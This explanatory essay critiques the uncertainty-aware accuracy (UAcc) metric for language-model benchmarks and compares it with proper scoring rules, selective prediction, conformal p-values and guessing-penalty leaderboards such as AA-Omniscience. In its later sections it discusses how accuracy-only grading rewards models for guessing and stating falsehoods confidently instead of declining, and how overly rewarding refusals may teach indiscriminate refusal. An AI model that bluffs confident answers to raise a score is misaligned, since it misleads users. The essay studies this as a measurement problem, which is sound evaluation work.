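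In this benchmark, that gap tends to be largest for the most accurate models, whose APS sets are much larger than their LAC sets. On reading comprehension, Qwen-14B's accuracy is 91.52%, and its sets average 1.00 option under LAC and 2.47 under APS. Its UAcc is therefore 224% under LAC and 91% under APS, and the published score of 157.5% is the average of the two. Computing UAcc from the accuracy and average set size (1.74) in the main results gives only 129%.

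The order of averaging can determine whether UAcc, which is meant to account for uncertainty, increases or reduces a model's lead. Qwen-14B is one of Ye and colleagues' main examples of an accurate but uncertain model. On HellaSwag, its accuracy is 19% higher than Yi-6B's in relative terms, but its average set size is also larger, at 2.02 against 1.88. Computing UAcc from those averages reduces its lead to 11%. Averaging the UAcc scores instead, as the paper does, raises the lead to about 42% (calculated here), because Qwen-14B's score of about 221% under LAC more than makes up for its loss under APS, where Yi-6B leads by 84.49% to 73.50%.

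### Counting accuracy twice

Set size depends on accuracy, because a model that more often ranks the correct option first needs smaller sets to reach 90% coverage. Accuracy therefore affects UAcc twice, directly through the numerator and indirectly through the denominator.

To see how much this matters, suppose the sets depend only on the ranks of the options, and the correct option either always comes second when the model is wrong or is spread evenly over the other three places. Accuracy then determines set size, so UAcc can't add any information about certainty within either column:

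| Accuracy | UAcc, correct option otherwise second | UAcc, otherwise spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 17% |
| 60% | 84% | 45% |
| 80% | 131% | 78% |
| 85% | 156% | 104% |
| 90% | 220% | 220% |
| 95% | 233% | 233% |

These values use six options, of which four can be correct. In the last column, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% almost triples UAcc, even though the model's mistakes follow the same pattern. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% increases UAcc by only 6%, because one option per set already provides enough coverage. From 90% upward, UAcc is accuracy multiplied by 2.45, so it can't separate the leading models on a saturated benchmark any better than accuracy can.

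GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU was 30% higher than GPT-3.5's in relative terms, but its UAcc would be 140% higher (calculated here) because its prediction sets were also much smaller. Some of that extra gap may reflect better-ordered guesses or a clearer separation of easy and hard questions. But a good part of it is the accuracy advantage counted a second time, and UAcc doesn't show how much.

Comparing models A and D from earlier avoids this problem because both have 60% accuracy. Their prediction sets average 3.25 and 2.20 options, so their UAcc scores on four-option questions are 37% and 55%. The difference comes entirely from how the models distribute their probabilities. UAcc is easiest to interpret when accuracy is equal, but then it gives the same ranking as set size.

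When two models differ in accuracy, UAcc weighs accuracy against set size at a fixed rate. Halving the set size raises the score as much as doubling accuracy does. Model B, with 40% accuracy and sets averaging 1.83 options, therefore scores 44%, ahead of Model A's 37%. This ranking is reasonable for a clinic that wants a short list of diagnoses, but the clinic could get the same information by comparing set sizes. The ranking is a poor guide for someone who will act on the model's first answer, because Model A's first answer is right 1.5 times as often as Model B's. No obvious use of a language model involves exactly the trade-off that UAcc assumes.

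### Extra options

Within one task, the factor √*K* is the same for every model, so it does not affect the ranking, but it matters when tasks have different numbers of options. Oddly, adding an option that is never correct raises UAcc even if no model ever puts it in a prediction set. Going from four options to six multiplies the score by √(6/4), or about 1.22, if accuracy and set size stay the same.

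The two never-correct options enlarge some models' sets, but if accuracy stays the same, UAcc still rises unless the sets grow by more than 22%. Of the 17 models that Ye and colleagues tested with and without these options, only Yi-6B had sets that grew by more than that. The other 16 would all get a higher UAcc, although the increase for Qwen-72B would be negligible. Llama-2-7B's would rise from 29% to 37% (calculated here). Its accuracy with four options isn't published, but it can't have been much higher than with six, because the model chose one of the extra options on only about 0.5% of questions.

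One could defend the factor on the grounds that two options out of six is a more informative set than two out of four, because it rules out more. That is true when the additional options are plausible answers. But the square root doesn't put tasks of different lengths on a common scale. For a model that guesses evenly among all *K* options, accuracy is 1/*K* and set size is 0.9*K*, so

$$\text{UAcc}_{\text{guess}} = \frac{\sqrt{K}}{0.9\,K^2}$$

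At 90% coverage, a model that guesses at random would get a UAcc of 13.9% with four options, 7.6% with six and 3.5% with ten. A perfect model would get 200%, 245% and 316%. Adding options lowers the score for guessing and raises the maximum, so a UAcc of 60% doesn't mean the same thing on a four-option test as on a ten-option test.

### The error rate and coverage

Unlike accuracy, UAcc also depends on the error rate. A higher error rate allows smaller sets, which raises the score without any change in the model. In the tests of LLaMA-13B by Kumar and colleagues, raising the error rate from 10% to 20% would increase UAcc by 50% in marketing but only 16% in formal logic (calculated here). A published UAcc is hard to interpret without the error rate, and scores at different error rates can't be compared.

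The choice of error rate can also change which model comes first. With four options and an error rate of 10%, Model A has an uncertainty-aware accuracy of 37%, and Model C, which has 50% accuracy and sets of 1.89 options, has 53%. At an error rate of 40%, Model A has 120% and Model C has 82%. Ye and colleagues tested three Llama-2 models at several error rates, but accuracy and set size rank those models the same way, so we can't tell from them how often this happens in practice.

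The formula doesn't include coverage, so a model can get a higher UAcc because its sets leave out the right answer more often. When Nguyen and colleagues gave a model false information about its earlier confidence, its UAcc on health claims would have risen by 30% (calculated here), although its accuracy stayed the same and its coverage fell sharply. Conformal prediction normally prevents coverage failures this large, but smaller differences in coverage are common, particularly with APS, and can decide close comparisons.

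Yi-34B's UAcc, for instance, would be about 1% higher without solved examples in the prompt, even though its accuracy and coverage were both lower.

### Overconfidence

Although UAcc is described as uncertainty-aware, it mostly doesn't penalise severely overconfident models, because confidence that is too high on every question hardly affects LAC sets. For example, the well-calibrated and overconfident versions of Model A both get a UAcc of 37%.

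For example, Gemma 3 12B was severely overconfident on the medical questions in the study by Azad and colleagues, but its slightly larger LAC sets only reduced its lead over InternVL3 2B from 31% in accuracy to 24% in UAcc (calculated here). A user who relied on the model's stated probabilities would be badly misled, and UAcc would not reflect the problem.

Without the random step, APS sets grow when a model is overconfident, which lowers UAcc. But they also grow when a model is confident and usually right, as with Qwen-14B on HellaSwag. With the random step, overconfidence can instead shrink the sets and raise UAcc. When Dabah and Tirer improved an image classifier's calibration, its sets grew, which would have lowered its UAcc by about 42%. UAcc is therefore not a reliable test of whether a model's confidence is justified with either version of APS.

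### What the metric is good for

The best argument for UAcc is practical. Leaderboards usually need one number per model, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between models that answer the same share of questions correctly. UAcc is quick to calculate from accuracy and average set size, and it needs no further tests or tuning once the prediction sets exist. Comparisons on a single task are also simple to interpret, since a 10% reduction in set size raises the score by about as much as an 11% relative increase in accuracy.

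Uncertainty-aware accuracy (UAcc) could help someone choose between Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-14B, whose average accuracies are too close to support a choice. Mixtral's prediction sets are slightly smaller, which gives it a UAcc of 89% against Qwen's 84% (calculated here from the averages). A buyer who wants small prediction sets therefore has some reason to choose Mixtral, although the set sizes alone would lead to the same choice.

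UAcc affects rankings much more when many models have similar accuracy, which is also when a second measure is most useful. Applying it to the averages that Kostumov and colleagues published for ten vision-language models would change the order of 12 of the 45 pairs. Monkey-Chat would drop from second place to eighth because of its large prediction sets, and CogAgent-VQA would rise from sixth to third (calculated here). But APS and the never-correct options both affect set sizes, so it isn't clear how much of Monkey-Chat's fall reflects its uncertainty.

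Users of UAcc can avoid several of its problems by using only LAC, keeping the error rate and the number of options fixed, and checking that coverage is nearly equal, but accuracy would still be counted twice. Reporting accuracy and set size next to the score would at least let readers see which of the two caused a change in rank.

### Removal and later use

The version of the paper published at NeurIPS 2024 reports accuracy, set size and coverage, and no longer uses UAcc. Ye and colleagues give no reason for dropping it. The conference abstract keeps the three findings about accuracy, model size and instruction tuning. These findings are about accuracy and set size separately, so UAcc's weaknesses don't affect them.

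Karim, Wang and Yuan also used the metric in *Beyond the Score* (2025), which studies automated essay scoring, where a model grades students' essays. They point out that most such systems give a single grade with no measure of confidence, which limits their use in high-stakes exams. To address this, they fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3 8B and Qwen-2.5 3B, on three collections of graded essays, then used conformal prediction to produce a set of possible grades for each essay. They chose UAcc to assess reliability because it "rewards models for being both correct and concise".

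Essay grading is a sensible use for prediction sets, since an examiner could accept the grade when a set contains only one and reread the essay when it contains four. But grades are ordered, unlike the options in ordinary multiple-choice questions, and set size ignores that order. On a six-point scale, a set containing grades 3 and 4 is much more useful to an examiner than a set containing 1 and 6, but both count as two options. Accuracy also ignores the order, so a grade that is off by one counts as just as wrong as one that is off by five. If two collections use scales with different numbers of grades, the √*K* factor makes their UAcc scores hard to compare, even for the same model.

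## Other scores that combine accuracy with certainty

Making a model's probabilities more extreme leaves its LAC sets, and so its UAcc, almost unchanged. Some older scores penalise this change and need no prediction sets. Other scores measure how well a model's confidence identifies the questions it should answer, or average set size over every error rate. These scores can rank the same two models differently.

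### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score compares the probability of every option with the truth. The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the correct option:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log} = -\ln p_{\text{correct}}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Both scores are averaged over questions, and lower is better. The version that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used covers only the chosen answer. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of 0.75 and a log score of 1.39. The worst possible Brier score is 2. The log score has no upper limit, so a model's average log score is infinite if it gives the correct option a probability of zero on even one question.

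Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting honest probabilities. Suppose a question has two options and A is right with probability 0.7, as far as the model can tell. If the model reports *q* for A, its expected Brier score is

$$2\left[0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2\right] = 0.42 + 2(q-0.7)^2$$

This is smallest at *q* = 0.7, and any departure in either direction adds to it.

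| Reported probability of A | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected probability on the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | infinite | 0.70 |

The score in the last column rewards a model for the probability it puts on the right answer. It is improper, though it looks reasonable, because it is highest when the model claims to be certain. Accuracy is the same for every *q* above 0.5, so it doesn't favor 0.7 over 1.0.

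### Ten questions under four scores

Suppose two models answer the same ten four-option questions. For simplicity, each model's four probabilities are the same on every question, and only the options they are assigned to change.

| | Probabilities, highest first | Correct option 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.70, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model F | 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

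Each model's LAC cut-off is chosen so that its prediction sets contain the correct option on nine of the ten questions. These sets have three options per question for Model E and two for Model F.

| | Model E | Model F | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% | E |
| Set size | 3.00 | 2.00 | F |
| UAcc | 47% | 60% | F |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.69 | E |

UAcc and the Brier score both combine accuracy with certainty, but different models score best on them. Model F has small prediction sets because the correct option is usually ranked second when its top answer is wrong. But its confidence is 90% and its accuracy is only 60%, a gap that the Brier score penalizes heavily. Its Brier score of 0.69 is only slightly better than the 0.75 it would get by giving every option the same probability.

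Overconfidence only partly explains Model F's worse Brier score. If Model F reported probabilities that matched its record (0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0), its Brier score would improve to 0.54, still behind Model E. Its log score would improve from 1.26 to 0.90, which is better than Model E's 0.94. The two proper scores would then rank the models differently, because the log score gives more credit for ruling out the fourth option. A proper score ensures that a model can't gain by misreporting its probabilities, but it doesn't settle which of two models is better when neither misreports.

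### Accuracy on the questions a model answers

Selective prediction lets a model decline the questions it is least sure of and measures its accuracy on the rest. *A*(*c*) is the accuracy among the most confident share *c* of its answers. The invented model in the calibration table at the start has 100 answers in three confidence bins. Its accuracy is 72% when it answers every question, 79% when it answers the 80 it is most confident about, and 90% when it answers only the top 50.

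The area under this curve condenses it into one number. Chau and colleagues average accuracy while rejecting between none and 90% of the questions:

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{0.9}\int_{0.1}^{1} A(c)\,dc$$

For the invented model, this gives about 85% if the order within each bin is random. Rejecting questions at random would give 72%.

Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them changes nothing, and a badly calibrated model can score very well. A well-calibrated model can also score poorly. Model E's top probability matches its accuracy on average, but it is 0.70 on every question, so it gives no basis for choosing which answers to withhold, and the curve stays flat at 70%. The area also rises with accuracy. As with UAcc, a difference between two models can therefore come from accuracy or from the order of the confidences, and it helps to report the accuracy at full participation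 alongside the area.

Conformal methods can choose the point at which a model stops answering. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, compute an uncertainty score for each written answer and set a threshold so that the model answers at least a chosen share of questions, 1 − α. They then bound the accuracy of those answers:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

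Here *c* is the number of the *n* calibration questions that the model got right, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of right answers that pass the threshold. Suppose a model is right on 600 of 1,000 questions, answers 500 of the 1,000, and keeps at least 75% of its right answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is then at least about 90%. This bound is not quite guaranteed, because *c*/*n* is only an estimate of the model's true accuracy. Across six datasets, Xu and colleagues' best method averaged 75.0% accuracy on the questions answered.

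### Set size at every error rate

A single error rate makes set size coarse and can decide which of two models looks more certain. Conformal p-values avoid the choice, because an option stays in the set at every error rate below its p-value. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, show that adding up the p-values is the same as averaging set size over all error rates:

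$$\sum_k \pi_k = \int_0^1 |C_\varepsilon|\,d\varepsilon$$

where $\pi_k$ is the p-value of option *k* and $C_\varepsilon$ is the prediction set at error rate ε. One p-value is usually large even for an excellent model, because the correct option should have a large one. Two common summaries therefore set the largest aside. "Fuzziness" is the sum of the others, and "unconfidence" is the second-largest p-value alone. Lower is better for both.

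With many calibration questions in the same proportions as the ten above, the p-values are 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for Model E and 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 for Model F. F looks more certain by fuzziness (0.5, against 0.6 for E), but E looks more certain by unconfidence (0.3, against 0.4 for F). In this simple case, fuzziness is the average number of wrong options ranked above the correct one, and unconfidence is the share of questions the model gets wrong. Using every error rate avoids the arbitrary choice of a single one but introduces another arbitrary choice, how much to count the lower-ranked options.

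Vovk and colleagues studied ten such criteria and asked which of them give the best score to ranking options by their true probabilities. Set size and the full sum of p-values do, but fuzziness and unconfidence do not when there are more than two options. Suppose a question has three options with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they are ranked by these probabilities, the second option has an average p-value of 0.35 (the 0.2 below it plus half of its own 0.3, with ties broken at random). A method that treats the last two options as tied gives each an average of 0.25, so it gets a better unconfidence score by ignoring the difference between 0.3 and 0.2. Vovk and colleagues compare these criteria to improper scoring rules, though they allow that some may still be useful.

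Chau and colleagues tested how useful they are for selective prediction with image classifiers. They also tried a compromise that averages the logarithm of set size over all error rates, which gives lower-ranked options some weight but less than fuzziness does. (Models E and F tie on it, at 0.46.) The figures are areas under the accuracy curve, in percent, using LAC:

| Measure used to reject images | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
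|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set size at a 10% error rate | 86.08 | 91.38 | 84.29 | 87.06 |
| Fuzziness | 86.42 | 97.56 | 84.11 | 82.36 |
| Unconfidence | 86.29 | 97.69 | 83.46 | 86.17 |
| Average log set size | 87.31 | 97.82 | 85.14 | 88.07 |
| Top probability | 87.28 | 96.73 | 85.30 | 86.88 |

Each column uses a single classifier, so accuracy can't explain the differences within it. The average log set size beat set size on all four collections, including at the two other error rates that Chau and colleagues tried, but the two traditional summaries did not. Fuzziness was almost five points worse than set size on ImageNetV2, perhaps because it gives hundreds of very unlikely classes the same weight as the plausible ones. This equal weighting would matter much less for a question with four options.

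The top probability, which needs no conformal prediction, came close to the best result on three of the collections and was the best on Tiny ImageNet. When the p-values were computed with APS and two related scores instead of LAC, the top probability had a higher average area than all five p-value summaries that Chau and colleagues tested, in all seven combinations of data and classifier. On this evidence, someone who only wants to know which answers to withhold has little reason to compute p-values.

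### Does accuracy-only scoring reward guessing?

All of these scores give a model some credit for expressing uncertainty, whereas accuracy gives none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this lack of credit is a main reason why language models state falsehoods confidently instead of expressing uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues point out that if a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A model that knows the answers to 60% of a four-option test scores 60% if it declines the rest, but 70% on average if it guesses. They looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench,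 may give partial credit. They conclude that adding a few specialised tests of hallucination won't help much while the tests that dominate leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

In the benchmark of Ye and colleagues, each time Yi-6B chose "I don't know", it missed any credit it might have gotten by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

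$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0.25 the penalty is 1/3, and the guesser in the example drops back to 60%, level with the model that declined. They want the threshold written into the instructions because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one are each following a rule of their own, and no single model can be best under every penalty.

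Later papers mostly accept the argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the result that never abstaining is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading. Xu and colleagues agree but object to the remedy. They warn that rewarding refusals too strongly can teach a model to refuse indiscriminately, and that there are too few benchmarks of this kind to train on without overfitting. They therefore add abstention after training, with a threshold that the user can adjust.

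A penalty for wrong answers also doesn't suit every task. A wrong date in a legal brief does harm, but a program that fails its tests may waste only the time taken to run them, and some of the code may be worth keeping. Kalai and colleagues would add confidence targets to SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, but the case for them seems weaker there than for factual questions.

The larger weakness is that neither the proof nor the survey of benchmarks tests the claim that current models guess because developers optimise for test scores. The proof only shows what a model would do if it maximised its score. The causal claim is plausible, but a training experiment that changed only the grading would be much better evidence.

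### What leaderboards report about certainty

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions. It prompts each model to state a confidence with its answer, and reports a calibration error beside the accuracy. This error is a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The invented model with an ECE of 0.09 would have a calibration error of 0.10 by this measure.

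Like ECE, this figure can improve just because a model answers more questions correctly, and a very hard test leaves a lot of room for that. The error also has no effect on a model's accuracy ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, now includes HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions, in its main index and scores it on correctness alone.

The same firm's AA-Omniscience benchmark does penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote factual questions with short answers in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers in each group, the main measures are

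$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. But the prompt doesn't include that threshold, so some of the difference between models may come from how they interpret "confident".

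At launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36%, had the highest net score because it guessed less. That score was only 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36. A penalty can therefore easily give a useless model a high rank. Jackson and colleagues point this out and note that no real model came close to declining everything.

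By autumn 2026, models with almost the same net score could behave very differently. The accuracies, hallucination rates and net scores below are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the original question set. The last two columns are calculated here and ignore partially correct answers.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
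|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 43 | 19% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 42 | 7.5% | 13% |

GPT-6 Astra is 13 points more accurate than Gemini 4 Argon but guesses far more often on questions it can't answer correctly, so the two rankings differ. The net scores are nearly equal only because the penalty for a wrong answer is one point. With a three-point penalty, Gemini 4 Argon would score about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6, assuming that neither changed its behaviour. The gap in hallucination rates is also larger than the difference a user would notice. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate is more than three times as high, but the proportion of its answers that are wrong is less than twice as high.

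In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced many of the questions, so newer figures aren't comparable with these. On the new version the firm measured hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the three highest accuracies, from 77% to 79%, at different effort settings. Two Gemini 4 models and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, have the three lowest hallucination rates.

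Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest net score, 67. Together with its accuracy of 79%, this implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57% (calculated here). It guesses on most of the questions it can't answer, but there are few of them, so about 12% of all its answers are wrong.

A model can know more without guessing more. GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy. This could count against Kalai and colleagues, since guessing fell sharply while most major benchmarks still gave no credit for declining to answer. It could also support them, since a prominent leaderboard by then penalised guesses, which is the kind of change they had asked for.

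None of these figures measures set size. In AA-Omniscience, a model either answers or declines, with no answer options or prediction sets. Suppose a model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each. Its hallucination rate depends on whether it states one of them or declines, but a prediction set containing both answers would have two members either way. A low rate is therefore evidence of caution, and can't be used to predict that Gemini 4 Argon would have small sets on a multiple-choice test.

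A closer match for multiple-choice questions is the Decision Score, which Artificial Analysis uses in a separate index for models that choose from fixed options and give each a probability. It includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. Each question earns

$$50\left(1 + c - (p-c)^2\right)$$

where *p* is the probability of the chosen answer and *c* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is accuracy minus a Brier score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. For a given answer, the expected score is highest when *p* is the true chance of being right, so exaggeration doesn't pay. Model E would score 74.5 and Model F 63.5, or 68 if F reported its confidence honestly (calculated here).

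When a model puts probability on "I don't know", *p* falls, so a right answer earns fewer points and a wrong one earns more. A wrong answer earns 9.5 points when *p* is 0.9 and 45.5 when it is 0.3. In Ye and colleagues' benchmark, putting probability on "I don't know" could only lower a model's accuracy or enlarge its prediction sets.
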